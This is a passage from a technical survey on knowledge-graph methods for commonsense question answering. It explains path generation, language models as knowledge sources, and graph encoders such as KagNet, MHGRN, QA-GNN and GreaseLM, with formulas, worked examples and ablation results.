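On the same CommonsenseQA test questions, the hybrid network reached 73.64% with RoBERTa-large, one percentage point above Wang and colleagues' system. Yan and colleagues asked five people to judge the graphs for 30 questions, each paired with its right answer. The raters judged 71.6% of the links taken from ConceptNet valid, compared with 78.5% of the links that the hybrid network kept. On a scale where 0 is unrelated, 1 is related and 2 leads directly to the answer, average helpfulness rose from 0.90 to 1.16, so the typical link was still only related to the question. The study left out wrong options, so it did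 not test whether the network supports them just as well.

CO-NNECT, which links sentences in arguments rather than questions and answers, can return no connection. It combines two language models fine-tuned on ConceptNet. One predicts the relation between two concepts. Its training data included random unrelated pairs, so it can also predict that there is none. The other takes a concept and a relation and generates a second concept, which lets it build paths of up to three hops. CO-NNECT keeps a step only if the new concept is similar enough to the target. When both models find a connection, it keeps the direct link.

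On one set of arguments, paths retrieved from ConceptNet connected 83% of 60,294 concept pairs, while CO-NNECT connected 40%. But over 70% of the relations in the retrieved paths were RelatedTo. For 100 sentence pairs, annotators rated 58% of the retrieved paths relevant or very relevant, compared with 89% of the direct links from the relation model and 77% of the paths from the concept-writing model. Replacing some of the vague relations in the retrieved paths with predicted ones raised their share from 58% to 64%. Weak coverage can therefore be high while strong coverage is poor.

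### Language models as a source of facts

All of these systems get new links from a language model, which raises the question of whether they need the graph at all. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) tested how many facts a model can recall without fine-tuning. Their commonsense test used 11,458 ConceptNet facts whose second concept was a single token. For each fact, they found a sentence written by volunteers, hid the second concept, and had the model fill the gap, as in "Ravens can ___".

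BERT-large's first choice was right for 19.2% of the ConceptNet facts, compared with 4.8% for always giving the most common answers for each relation. Petroni and colleagues call results like this a lower bound, because a model may fail on one wording and succeed on another. The scoring also accepts only the answer in ConceptNet. For "A pond is for ___", that answer was "fish", and BERT's top choices were "swimming" and "fishing". Multiple-choice questions are easier in this respect, since the model only has to score the right option above four others.

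The test may also overestimate the model, because a model can fill a gap correctly when two words often appear together, without having learned anything like the relation between them.

In *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 write the relevant fact as a sentence, without using a graph. They gave it an instruction, five examples they had written themselves, and a new question. Each example paired a question with a statement that helps answer it without stating the answer. For a question about how many wings penguins have, the statement was "Birds have two wings. Penguin is a kind of bird."

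GPT-3 wrote up to 20 statements per question. A second model then answered the question once without help and once with each statement in front of it. An option's score is the highest probability it gets in any of these attempts:

score(*a*) ∝ max over *m* of *p*(*a* | statement *m*, question)

where *m* = 0 stands for the question alone. For the question "Where does a heifer's master live?", the statement that a heifer's master is a farmer raised the probability of "farm house" from 0.01 to 0.92.

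Unlike the path generator, GPT-3 wrote its statements from the question without the answer options, so it couldn't tailor them to support each option. But the system still picks the statement that makes the second model most confident, and that statement may be false.

How much the statements helped depended on the second model. On CommonsenseQA's development questions, they raised the accuracy of the language model T5, without fine-tuning, from 39.89% to 47.26%, while random sentences from GPT-3 lowered it to 21.79%. UnifiedQA, a fine-tuned model, rose only from 85.18% to 85.34%, or about two questions. Random sentences raised it to 85.42%, so the content of the statements made no visible difference for UnifiedQA.

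True facts from a good source still helped more than generated ones. QASC is a set of science questions whose writers recorded the two facts behind each question. On its development questions, T5 without fine-tuning scored 48.16% alone, 58.32% with generated statements and 76.89% with the recorded facts. Accuracy would therefore improve considerably if a graph contained the right fact and the system could find it.

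### Is a generated path just a guess?

A generated path can include links that ConceptNet doesn't contain. One could object that such a path is a language model's guess written in the graph's notation. If so, it isn't evidence that the graph holds a useful fact, and the notation could make it look more reliable than it is. The generator also gets the answer option as input and nearly always produces a path to it, whether the option is right or wrong.

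ConceptNet still shapes the generated paths. Fine-tuning on its walks teaches GPT-2 which relations exist and what kinds of concepts they connect. In Wang and colleagues' tests, every relation the generator used came from the permitted set, and 98.6% of the concepts it used on CommonsenseQA were in ConceptNet. Training on ConceptNet paths also greatly improved the KEEP system, though the paths it trained on led to correct answers.

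Separating the two views requires removing each source in turn. Wang and colleagues removed the text by training a generator of the same design on ConceptNet walks alone, without pretraining. It scored 68.75% on CommonsenseQA, almost exactly what RoBERTa-large scored with no graph. So most of the gain depends on what GPT-2 learned from ordinary text, which favours the objection.

The opposite test would keep GPT-2's pretraining and remove ConceptNet, for example by fine-tuning on walks with shuffled relations, or by using GPT-2's vectors for the two concept names with no path between them. The published variants don't include this test, so the gain could come just from adding a second language model to RoBERTa. There is some indirect evidence that the graph helps, since adding retrieved paths to generated ones raised accuracy by 1.1 points on CommonsenseQA and 2.8 on OpenBookQA. But when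 the system also had science facts as text, adding retrieved paths lowered OpenBookQA accuracy from 80.05% to 79.15%.

I think the objection is mostly right about where the new facts come from, but they can still be useful. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on questions about numbers, GPT-3 improved by 9.0% when it was given statements it had written itself. Writing a fact down can help a model use what it has already learned. A gain from generated paths is therefore weak support for the premise that the graph holds the fact.

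### Graphs written by language models

Some recent work uses a language model to write the whole graph. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for customs that differ between countries, which older graphs mostly leave out. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write facts about daily life in China, Indonesia, Japan, England and Egypt, on 65 subjects such as weddings, food and traditional games.

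Each fact is an if-then link between two actions, with one of five relations, such as what a person will want to do next or what others will do. GPT-4o wrote an initial set of links, then spent three more rounds breaking existing links into smaller steps and adding what happens afterwards. The program merged new actions with very similar existing ones, which joined the links into paths. This produced 37,363 links in English and 16,709 in the countries' own languages.

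Two native speakers per country judged samples. They marked 81% to 97% of the English links correct, but fewer as specific to the country: 81% for China, 57% for Egypt and 40% for both England and Indonesia. The English links were usually better than those in the local language. For Egypt, only 13% of the Arabic links were culturally specific. Results for paths were less consistent. For Japan, 43% of the English paths were coherent, compared with 64% of the Japanese ones.

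Tonga and colleagues then put the most relevant links or paths into the prompts of twelve smaller models that answered questions about Indonesian and Arab culture. On the Indonesian questions, average accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.2 points, depending on the language and on whether the prompt contained single links or a path. On the Arab questions, single links in Arabic raised it by 0.4 points, but the other three versions lowered it by 0.7 to 1.5.

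Individual models differed widely from these averages. With Arabic links, one version of Qwen2.5 rose from 49.3% to 59.6%, while one version of Gemma 2 fell from 57.3% to 42.9%. Before they got any help, half of the models scored within two points of random guessing on the Arab questions (33.3%, with three options per question), so changes in their scores are weak evidence of whether the graph's facts were right.

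## Encoding paths as vectors

Once a system has retrieved or generated the paths that make up a subgraph for a question and an answer option, a graph encoder turns that subgraph into a single vector *g*, which helps score the option. Subgraphs vary in size but *g* always has the same length, so every encoder discards some information, which then can't affect the answer. For example, an encoder that ignores relation labels can't distinguish AtLocation from Antonym, however good the search was.

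The three encoders below date from 2017 to 2020, and the CommonsenseQA systems that used them read the question with BERT or RoBERTa. Some later systems replaced these encoders with networks that process the question and graph together. Others used simple counting networks, which *GNN is a Counter?* (2021) reports were more accurate, or put the paths in a large language model's prompt.

### Relation networks: one triple at a time

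The relation network comes from work on questions about images. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, gave it a set of objects *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on, and computed

output = *F*( Σ *G*(*o*ᵢ, *o*ⱼ) ).

*G* is a small neural network that takes two objects and produces a vector describing how they relate. The design sums these vectors over all pairs, and a second small network, *F*, turns the total into an answer. It scored 95.5% on a test about scenes of coloured 3D shapes, with questions such as whether any rubber object is as big as the yellow cylinder. The best earlier system scored 68.5% and people scored 92.6%.

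A sum comes out the same in any order, which suits a subgraph, since its links have no natural order. The network also doesn't have to consider every pair. Santoro and colleagues point out that it can take a list of the pairs that matter, and a commonsense graph supplies that list along with a label for each pair. Feng and colleagues therefore adapt the formula to

*g* = Pool { MLP([*h*ⱼ ; *e*ᵣ ; *h*ᵢ]) : *j* in *Q*, *i* in *A*, (*j*, *r*, *i*) in *E* }

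where

- *Q* is the set of concepts in the question and *A* the set of concepts in the option
- *E* is the set of triples in the retrieved subgraph
- *h*ⱼ and *h*ᵢ are the vectors of a question concept *j* and an option concept *i*, and *e*ᵣ is the vector of the relation *r* between them
- the square brackets join the three vectors end to end
- MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small neural network that turns the joined vector into a new one
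- Pool combines the results into one vector, for example by averaging them.

For the glue-stick question, the option "office" gives the triple (glue stick, AtLocation, office) and "classroom" gives (glue stick, AtLocation, classroom). The two inputs differ only in the vector of the last concept. The path from *adult* through *work* to *office*, which would determine the answer, is left out because *work* is in neither the question nor the option.

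To let the network take longer paths, Wang and colleagues replace the single relation vector with the element-by-element product of the path's relation vectors. This product ignores the order of the relations. If AtLocation were (2, 1) and UsedFor were (3, 5), the product would be (6, 5) in either order. But AtLocation followed by UsedFor leads from an object to what people do where it is kept, while UsedFor followed by AtLocation leads to the place where people do what the object is for. The formula also leaves out the concepts in the middle, so a path from *glue stick* to *work* through *office* gets the same vector as one through *classroom* with the same relations.

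With many paths, a plain average gives a useless path as much say as a good one. Wang and colleagues use attention instead, which is a weighted average whose weights the model computes for each question. A path with vector *p* gets the raw score

*a*ₚ = *s*ᵀ tanh(*W* *p* + *b*)

where *s* is the text vector of the question and option, and *W* and *b* are numbers that the system learns in training. The function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1, and *s*ᵀ multiplies the result by *s*, number by number, and adds up the products. A softmax then turns the raw scores into weights.

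### KagNet: reading each path in order

KagNet reads each path as a sequence, which preserves the order of the relations and the intermediate concepts. *Commonsense for Generative Multi-Hop Question Answering Tasks* (2018) describes an earlier system that does the same for questions about a passage of text. It follows ConceptNet links from a concept in the question to one in the passage, then to another in the passage, and then to any neighbour, as in *house* to *child*. Feng and colleagues group the two systems together because both extract paths and feed them to a sequence model.

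KagNet's encoder has three stages.

**Adjusting the concepts.** Each concept starts with its TransE vector, which is the same for every question. A graph convolutional network then mixes in the vectors of its neighbours in the subgraph:

*h*ᵢ′ = σ( *W*_self *h*ᵢ + Σ (1/|*N*ᵢ|) *W* *h*ⱼ )

*h*ᵢ is the concept's current vector and *h*ᵢ′ is its new one. *N*ᵢ is the set of its neighbours, |*N*ᵢ| is their number, and the sum runs over every neighbour *j*. *W*_self and *W* are learned matrices, and σ is a simple non-linear function. KagNet applies this update twice. The update is meant to separate the senses of a word like "close", whose neighbours differ between a question about a door and one about distance.

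This stage ignores relation labels and the direction of links. Lin and colleagues chose this because a separate matrix for every relation gives the network too many parameters to learn and, in their view, makes poor use of paths longer than one link. They also hoped the network would learn from the shape of the subgraph even without relation labels, since short and dense connections between question and option might be a sign of a plausible answer.

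KagNet introduces the relation labels when it encodes paths. For each triple on a path, it concatenates the vectors of the first concept, the relation and the second concept. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes these triple vectors in order and updates an internal state at each step, so its output for each triple depends on the ones before it. KagNet runs one LSTM in each direction and concatenates the first and last states into a vector for the path. Changing a relation, a middle concept or the order of the links therefore generally changes the path vector.

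**Weighting paths, then pairs.** Suppose *P*ₖ is the *k*-th path between question concept *i* and option concept *j*. KagNet first computes a vector from the text alone,

*T*ᵢⱼ = MLP([*s* ; *c*ᵢ ; *c*ⱼ]),

where *s* is BERT's vector for the question and option, and *c*ᵢ and *c*ⱼ are the vectors of the two concepts. It uses this vector to score the paths within the pair, and then scores the pairs against each other:

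- path score: αₖ = *T*ᵢⱼ *W*₁ LSTM(*P*ₖ)
- pair vector: *R*ᵢⱼ = Σ softmax(αₖ) LSTM(*P*ₖ), over the paths in the pair
- pair score: βᵢⱼ = *s* *W*₂ *T*ᵢⱼ
- graph vector: *g* = Σ softmax(βᵢⱼ) [*R*ᵢⱼ ; *T*ᵢⱼ], over all pairs

*W*₁ and *W*₂ are learned matrices. A last small network turns *g* into a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose the pair *adult* and *office* gets 0.6 of the weight across pairs, and the path through *work* gets 0.8 of the weight within that pair. The path's overall weight is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Having two levels lets KagNet reduce the influence of all the paths in a pair at once. If the matcher returns *sort* for the television question, for example, all of that concept's paths may be bad. Their weights still add up to one within each pair, so only a low weight on the pair can reduce them all together.

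The pair score βᵢⱼ does not include the paths, so a pair can get a high weight whatever its paths contain. *T*ᵢⱼ also goes directly into KagNet's graph vector *g*, so part of *g* comes from BERT. If a pair has no path, KagNet uses a random vector for *R*ᵢⱼ, and the pair still contributes *T*ᵢⱼ.

Lin and colleagues removed parts of the encoder one at a time. Accuracy on the in-house test questions fell from 57.16% to 56.11% without the graph convolution, to 56.05% without the weights on paths and to 56.13% without the weights on pairs. Each removal led to about 13 fewer correct answers out of 1,241. Replacing the whole encoder with a network that has a separate matrix for each relation and does not use paths led to about 26 fewer. These differences are small, and Lin and colleagues do not report how much they varied between training runs.

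The KagNet paper examines what the system relied on by picking the concept pairs with the highest weights, then the top one or two paths for each pair. For a question about what you fill with ink to write on A4 paper, KagNet correctly chose fountain pen, while BERT chose printer. The top paths included a PartOf link from *ink* to *fountain pen* and a path between the same two concepts through *container*. The concept *fountain*, a stray match, got little weight.

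### MHGRN: sending messages along whole paths

KagNet runs its LSTM on every path, and the number of paths rises steeply as subgraphs grow. Feng and colleagues designed MHGRN (multi-hop graph relation network) to keep relations and their order without that much computation. It also starts from richer concept vectors than KagNet does. To make them, they wrote each ConceptNet triple as a sentence, ran the sentences through BERT-large, and averaged the vectors of each concept's words over every sentence that mentions it.

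The encoder then works as follows.

1. It sorts concepts into three types: in the question, in the option, or neither. Each type has its own learned matrix *U* and vector *b*, which turn a concept's starting vector *h*ⱼ into *x*ⱼ = *U* *h*ⱼ + *b*.
2. Every concept *i* collects messages from the concepts at the far end of all paths that lead to it. For paths of *k* hops, the total is

   *z*ᵢ(*k*) = Σ (α / *d*) *W*ₖ(*r*ₖ) ⋯ *W*₁(*r*₁) *x*ⱼ

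The sum runs over all *k*-hop paths to *i*, each starting at some concept *j* and following relations *r*₁ to *r*ₖ. *W*ₜ(*r*) is a learned matrix for relation *r* in position *t* on the path, α is the path's attention score, and *d* is the sum of these scores, so the weights add up to one.
3. It averages the totals for one hop, two hops and so on up to *K* into one vector *z*ᵢ, with weights that depend on the text vector *s*. *z*ᵢ can therefore come mostly from direct links for one question and from two-hop paths for another.
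4. It updates the concept to *h*ᵢ′ = σ(*V* *h*ᵢ + *V*′ *z*ᵢ), where *V* and *V*′ are learned matrices.
5. It pools the updated vectors of the option's concepts into *g*.

Paths shorter than *K* hops go through extra "padding" matrices, so that every message passes through *K* matrices and ends up at a similar scale.

Multiplying relation matrices preserves the order of relations in a path, which the relation network loses. Suppose one relation's matrix swaps the two numbers in a vector and another's doubles the first number. Starting from (1, 3), swapping and then doubling gives (6, 1), while doubling and then swapping gives (3, 2). Multiplication also greatly reduces the number of matrices to learn. MHGRN uses 34 relations, counting reversed ones, so there are 34³ = 39,304 possible three-hop sequences. Learning a separate matrix for each sequence would be impractical, but learning 34 matrices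 for each of the three positions requires only 102.

The scores α come from what Feng and colleagues call structured relational attention:

α ∝ exp( *f*(type of *j*, *s*) + Σ δ(*r*ₜ, *s*) + Σ τ(*r*ₜ, *r*ₜ₊₁) + *f*′(type of *i*, *s*) )

The functions *f* and *f*′ score the types of the first and last concept, given the text. They let the model learn, for example, to pass messages only from question concepts to option concepts. The function δ scores each relation against the text. The table τ holds one learned number for every ordered pair of relations that can follow each other.

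Feng and colleagues argue that the model needs τ to avoid senseless combinations of relations, even when each relation might look useful alone. For example, AtLocation followed by CapableOf leads in ConceptNet from *glue stick* to *office* to "page my crush". They also want to discourage RelatedTo followed by RelatedTo.

For example, suppose δ is 1.0 for AtLocation and 0.2 for RelatedTo, and τ is 0.3 for AtLocation followed by RelatedTo and −1.0 for RelatedTo twice. If the two sequences have the same start type and the same end type, their δ and τ terms sum to 1.5 and −0.6, so the first gets *e*^2.1, or about 8, times the weight of the second. Without τ, the ratio would be about 2.2.

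On the in-house development questions, removing structured relational attention lowered accuracy from 74.45% to 73.26%, or about 15 fewer correct answers out of 1,221. Removing only the scores for relations gave 73.55%, and removing only the scores for concept types gave 73.92%. These are averages over four training runs, and the spread between runs was up to 0.7 points for some versions, so the ranking of the parts is uncertain.

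MHGRN uses the concepts in the middle of a path only to link its two ends, and neither formula contains them. The message depends only on the first concept's vector and the relations, and the attention score depends only on the relations and the types of the two end concepts. Two paths that differ only in the middle concept therefore send the same message with the same weight.

### Adding up paths without listing them

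Step 2 can sum over every path without listing each one, because paths that pass through the same concept share computation. It can therefore need less computation than KagNet.

Take a question that mentions *child*, *sit* and *desk*, with *schoolroom* as an answer option. Suppose all three question concepts link to both *classroom* and *school*, and both of those link to *schoolroom*, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 two-hop paths. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each vector be a single number, with 1 for *child*, 2 for *sit* and 3 for *desk*. Suppose also that the first relation multiplies a message by 2, the second multiplies it by 5, and all paths have equal weight.

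The three paths through *classroom* give 1 × 2 × 5 = 10, 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 and 3 × 2 × 5 = 30, and the three through *school* give the same values. Computing the total of 120 this way takes 12 multiplications.

The alternative is to keep a running total at each concept:

1. *Classroom* receives (1 + 2 + 3) × 2 = 12, and so does *school*.
2. *Schoolroom* receives (12 + 12) × 5 = 120.

This takes three multiplications. Adding another layer of two concepts before *schoolroom*, with every possible link, would double the number of paths to 12. Listing them would then take 36 multiplications, while the running totals would need five.

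This is dynamic programming, which solves a problem in stages and reuses the result of each stage. It works here because matrices follow the same rule as numbers, where 1 × 2 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 2 equals (1 + 2 + 3) × 2. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) state the principle generally in *Neural Bellman-Ford Networks*, for systems that predict missing links in a graph. They note that methods that encode each path with a recurrent network, such as an LSTM, have been limited to paths of about three links.

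Attention complicates the computation because the weights differ from path to path. But each weight is the exponential of a sum, which equals a product of exponentials, so the algorithm can multiply in one factor at each hop. The factor for τ depends on both the previous relation and the next one, so the algorithm keeps a separate running total at each concept for every relation by which messages can arrive. To send messages along a relation, it multiplies each total by the factor for the arriving and outgoing relations, then adds the results.

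The divisor *d* comes from a second run of the same algorithm, with ones in place of the concept vectors and without the relation matrices. In the example, *classroom* and *school* each receive 3 and *schoolroom* receives 6. The average message is then 120 / 6 = 20.

KagNet can't use this shortcut because an LSTM's state after *classroom* depends non-linearly on the earlier steps in the path. Running the LSTM on a sum of states doesn't give the sum of the outputs for each state. KagNet's attention also needs each finished path vector before it can assign weights. KagNet therefore has to compute paths one by one to encode them whole, including their middle concepts.

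### What path encoders cost

Feng and colleagues compare the costs for a dense subgraph, meaning one where every relation could link every two concepts. For paths of up to *K* hops among *n* concepts with *m* relations, the time grows as

- *m*^*K* × *n*^(*K*+1) × *K* for KagNet
- *m*² × *n*² × *K* for MHGRN.

KagNet's formula is the number of possible paths multiplied by their length. In MHGRN's formula, *n*² is the number of pairs of concepts that a link could join, and *m*² is the number of pairs of relations that can follow each other. The number of hops is an exponent in KagNet's formula but not in MHGRN's.

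With 50 concepts and 17 relations, KagNet takes 17² × 50³ × 2 = 72,250,000 steps for two hops, while MHGRN takes 17² × 50² × 2 = 1,445,000. A third hop makes the gap far larger.

| Hops | KagNet | MHGRN | KagNet ÷ MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72,250,000 | 1,445,000 | 50 |
| 3 | 92,118,750,000 | 2,167,500 | 42,500 |

These are growth rates rather than running times, because they leave out how long each step takes. They also exaggerate the difference for real subgraphs, which are sparse. If no concept has more than Δ links, the formulas become *m*^*K* × *n* × *K* × Δ^*K* for KagNet and *m*² × *n* × *K* × Δ for MHGRN. With at most ten links per concept, KagNet would take 10 times as many steps as MHGRN at two hops and 1,700 times as many at three.

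The two models differ even more in memory than in time. KagNet's memory use scales the same way as its time, while MHGRN's scales as *m* × *n* × *K*. In the dense example with two hops, that comes to 72 million units for KagNet and 1,700 for MHGRN.

Feng and colleagues found that MHGRN's training time grew linearly with the number of hops. In theory, MHGRN should take *m* times as long to train as R-GCN (relational graph convolutional network), an encoder that has a matrix for each relation but passes messages only between neighbours. In practice the ratio only approached two, because graphics processors can do many matrix multiplications at once.

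### Reading one path back out

MHGRN never lists its paths, so showing a user one of them takes an extra procedure, which Feng and colleagues call path decoding. It has three steps:

1. Choose the option concept with the highest weight in the final pooling.
2. Choose the path length with the highest weight for that concept.
3. Among paths of that length ending at that concept, find the one with the highest attention score α.

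The last step uses dynamic programming again, but the program stores the best score so far for each concept instead of a total. It also records which link that score came from, so it can trace the best-scoring path back to its start.

For the option *schoolroom*, the procedure might choose two hops and return

child → AtLocation → classroom → Synonym → schoolroom

This example from Feng and colleagues reads well as a reason: children are found in classrooms, and a schoolroom is a classroom.

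MHGRN uses less information than this line shows. Its version of ConceptNet merges Synonym into RelatedTo, which loses the fact that the last link means "the same thing". The attention score also ignores the middle concept, so if *child* reached *schoolroom* through some other concept by the same two relations, that path would tie with the one through *classroom*. If *desk* also had an AtLocation link to *classroom*, its path would tie with the one from *child*, since both are question concepts. The program has to pick one of the tied paths, and the score doesn't indicate which one a reader would find most convincing.

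The procedure also ranks paths by weight, not by their effect on the option's score. A message with a modest weight can affect the score more than one with a higher weight if its vector is large. The path that receives the most attention in MHGRN therefore may not explain the answer.

### Paths and neighbourhoods

A path encoder treats the whole sequence of relations from start to end as a unit, while a neighbourhood encoder only passes information to each concept across that concept's own links.

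R-GCN, which *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2017) introduces, is a neighbourhood encoder with labels. It updates a concept by

*h*ᵢ′ = σ( (1/|*N*ᵢ|) Σ *W*ᵣ *h*ⱼ )

where the sum runs over every neighbour *j*, and *W*ᵣ is the matrix for the relation *r* that links *j* to *i*. This is Feng and colleagues' version of the formula. MHGRN's step 2 with *K* = 1 is nearly the same thing, with attention added.

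Stacking neighbourhood layers makes the two kinds less distinct. The first layer adds information from *child* to the vector for *classroom*, and the second adds information from *classroom* to the vector for *schoolroom*, so information travels two hops, through one relation's matrix and then another's. But by then the *classroom* vector combines information from everything linked to *classroom* and has passed through the non-linear function σ. The network has no weight for the path from *child* to *schoolroom*, and it can't lower a relation's weight because of the relation before it, as τ does. This is why Feng and colleagues say such networks can't show which path they used.

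| Encoder | Encodes | Relation labels | Order of relations | Middle concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation network | single triples | yes | only one relation | none |
| Relation network, several hops | paths | yes | lost | ignored |
| KagNet, graph convolution | neighbourhoods | ignored | lost | blended |
| KagNet, LSTM | paths | yes | kept | kept |
| R-GCN | neighbourhoods | yes | only through stacked layers | blended |
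| MHGRN | paths | yes | kept | ignored |

An encoder that preserves a path's order and labels lets a model use them, but the trained model may still make little use of either.

Later work has mostly gone back to passing messages between neighbouring concepts. QA-GNN does this one link at a time, with the relation as part of each message. *SmoGVLM* (2026) describes a small model that answers questions about images by running neighbourhood layers over a ConceptNet subgraph and merging the result into a language model. One attraction is that this approach can need less computation. QA-GNN represents each relation as a vector instead of a matrix, and Yasunaga and colleagues give its running time as *n*² × *K* for a dense graph with *n* concepts and *K* layers. For 50 concepts and two layers, that is 5,000 steps, compared with 1,445,000 for MHGRN.

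## Joining the question and the graph in one network

In KagNet and MHGRN, the text vector helps set the weights on the paths, but it isn't part of the messages passed between concepts. The graph also can't change how the language model encodes the text.

Yasunaga and colleagues suspected that this separation makes it harder to handle details of wording, such as negation, that concept matching misses. Their system, QA-GNN, therefore adds the question to the graph as a node.

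### Adding a node for the question

For each answer option, QA-GNN builds what Yasunaga and colleagues call a working graph:

1. RoBERTa-large reads the question and option and produces the text vector *s*.
2. The system retrieves the subgraph and keeps the 200 concepts with the highest relevance scores.
3. It adds one new node, the context node, whose starting vector is *s*.
4. It links the context node to every matched concept. One new relation marks concepts from the question and another marks concepts from the option.
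5. It gives each node one of four types: context, question concept, option concept or other.

*GNN is a Counter?* gives a total of 38 relations: the 17 merged ConceptNet relations, the two new ones, and a reverse version of each. Because every link has a reverse, the context node both sends and receives messages.

### One round of message passing

In each round, every node *s* sends a message to each neighbour *t* and to itself. (The subscript *s* stands for the sending node here, not the text vector.) The network first builds a vector for the link, then the message:

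- link: *r*ₛₜ = *f*ᵣ(relation, type of *s*, type of *t*)
- message: *m*ₛₜ = *f*ₘ(*h*ₛ, *u*ₛ, *r*ₛₜ)

*h*ₛ is the sender's current vector and *u*ₛ is a vector for its type. Each *f* is a small learned function. The next step decides how much weight the message gets:

- query: *q*ₛ = *f*(*h*ₛ, *u*ₛ, ρₛ)
- key: *k*ₜ = *f*′(*h*ₜ, *u*ₜ, ρₜ, *r*ₛₜ)
- raw score: γₛₜ = (*q*ₛ · *k*ₜ) / √*D*
- weight: αₛₜ = exp(γₛₜ) / Σ exp(γₛₜ′)

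Here ρ is a node's relevance score, turned into a vector, and *D* is the length of the vectors, which is 200. The dot multiplies the query and key number by number and adds up the products. The sum in the last line runs over all the nodes *t*′ that *s* sends to, including itself. Finally, each node updates its vector:

*h*ₜ′ = *f*ₙ( Σ αₛₜ *m*ₛₜ ) + *h*ₜ

The sum runs over every node that sends a message to *t*. Adding the old *h*ₜ at the end keeps the information already in *t*'s representation.

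For the glue-stick question and the option "office", suppose the subgraph contains *adult*, *use*, *glue stick*, *office* and *work*, with three ConceptNet links: *glue stick* AtLocation *office*, *adult* CapableOf *work*, and *office* UsedFor *work*. The context node links to all of these except *work*, which is in neither the question nor the option. In the first round:

- *Glue stick* sends messages to *office*, the context node and itself. With invented raw scores of 1.5, 0.5 and 0, the weights are 63%, 23% and 14%.
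- *Office* receives messages from *glue stick*, *work*, the context node and itself.
- *Work* receives messages from *adult*, *office* and itself.
- The context node receives messages from the four matched concepts and itself.

In the second round, *work* sends *office* a vector that now includes information from *adult*, which completes the path that favours "office". But information from *adult* also reaches *office* through the context node in the same round. That route uses no ConceptNet facts, and it puts every question concept two links away from every option concept, even when ConceptNet has no path between them.

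For the option "classroom", the context node starts from a different vector because the text ends in "classroom". Its messages are therefore different starting in the first round, even where the ConceptNet links look the same.

The weights add up to one over the messages a node sends, not those it receives. If *work* gives *office* half of its weight, the context node gives it a fifth and *office* keeps a quarter of its own, the weights on messages arriving at *office* add up to 0.95, and a link from another concept would raise that total. A concept with more incoming links can therefore receive more, which gives the network an easy way to encode how many connections an option has.

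After five rounds, the score combines three vectors:

score(*q*, *a*) = MLP(*s*, *c*, *g*)

Here *s* is the original text vector, *c* is the final vector of the context node, and *g* is pooled from the final vectors of the concepts. Training adjusts the language model and the graph network together.

### What each part of QA-GNN contributes

Yasunaga and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time and measured accuracy on the 1,221 in-house development questions.

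| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, no graph | 73.07% |
| No links between context node and concepts | 74.81% |
| No node types | 75.41% |
| No relevance scores | 75.56% |
| No relations | 75.61% |
| Context node linked to every concept | 76.38% |
| Full system, five rounds | 76.54% |

Removing the context node's links lowers accuracy the most, by 1.73 points or about 21 questions. That is half of the full system's 3.47-point gain over RoBERTa-large. The other half remains without those links. The text then sends no messages, but it still affects the message weights through the relevance scores.

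Without the types, the system answers about 14 fewer questions correctly, and without the relations about 11 fewer, much the same as without the relevance scores. These three drops are too close to rank, because the full system's accuracy varied by about 0.2 points between training runs and the paper gives no such figure for the reduced versions. *GNN is a Counter?* gives conflicting evidence about the relevance scores, where a method that removes unneeded parts of a network during training could remove the layer that processes them without lowering QA-GNN's accuracy.

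The number of rounds matters about as much as these features. Three rounds gave 75.53%, four gave 76.34%, six gave 76.21% and seven gave 75.96%. Yasunaga and colleagues suggest that five rounds are enough for a message to leave the context node, cross three links between concepts and return.

### GreaseLM: exchanging information at every layer

In QA-GNN, the language model finishes encoding the text before the graph network starts, so the graph can't affect the vector for the word "adults". The graph network receives the whole text as one vector.

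Zhang, Bosselut and colleagues (2022), in *GreaseLM*, let the two encoders exchange information while both are still working. RoBERTa-large has 24 layers, each of which updates the vector of every token. For CommonsenseQA, GreaseLM runs the first 19 layers on the text alone and pairs each of the last five with a layer of a graph network. The text has an extra "interaction token" at the front, and the graph has an "interaction node" linked to the matched concepts. Each of the five paired layers does three things:

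1. The text layer updates all the tokens, including the interaction token.
2. The graph layer updates all the concepts and the interaction node.
3. A small network takes the vectors of the interaction token and interaction node, mixes them, and splits the result into a new vector for each.

Ordinary words and concepts take no part in the third step. In the next layer, the word "adults" can take in information from the interaction token, and the concept *office* can take it in from the interaction node. The graph can then influence how the model reads the words, which can in turn influence the concepts a layer later. The graph layers are a simplified version of QA-GNN's that leaves out the relevance scores. The weights on the messages that a concept receives add up to one.

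GreaseLM reached 78.5% on the development questions and 74.2% on the in-house test questions, compared with 76.5% and 73.4% for QA-GNN. The test difference is about ten questions out of 1,241, and accuracy varied between runs by 0.4 points for GreaseLM and 0.9 for QA-GNN. On OpenBookQA, where both systems also had science facts as text, GreaseLM scored 84.8% and QA-GNN 82.8%, a difference of ten questions out of 500.

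Removing the exchange lowered accuracy on the development questions to 76.5%, the same as QA-GNN, so the exchange accounts for the whole advantage there. The benefit depends on the design. Accuracy was no better than without the exchange when the network exchanged information at every other layer (76.3%) or had seven paired layers instead of five (76.2%). Zhang and colleagues compared these designs on the development questions, which may be why the advantage over QA-GNN is 2.0 points there and only 0.8 on the test questions.

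One of Zhang and colleagues' results is hard to interpret, though it looks like strong evidence for the graph. GreaseLM starts from the same kind of BERT-large concept vectors as MHGRN. When they started it from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to 60.8%, 12 points below RoBERTa-large alone. A system that had learned to ignore a useless graph would have stayed near 73%, so the random vectors did more than remove useful knowledge. Starting from TransE vectors, which contain only the graph's own structure, gave 77.7%.

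### Richer links between text and graph

GreaseLM still passes all information between the text and the graph through one token and one node. *JointLK* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2021) removes this bottleneck by letting every question token and every concept attend to each other. It also uses the attention weights to drop irrelevant concepts as it goes. It scored 74.43% on the in-house test questions. *Relation-Aware Language-Graph Transformer for Question Answering* (2022) returns to treating relations as the main unit. It turns each chain of relations between two concepts into a token and processes these tokens together with the words in one network.

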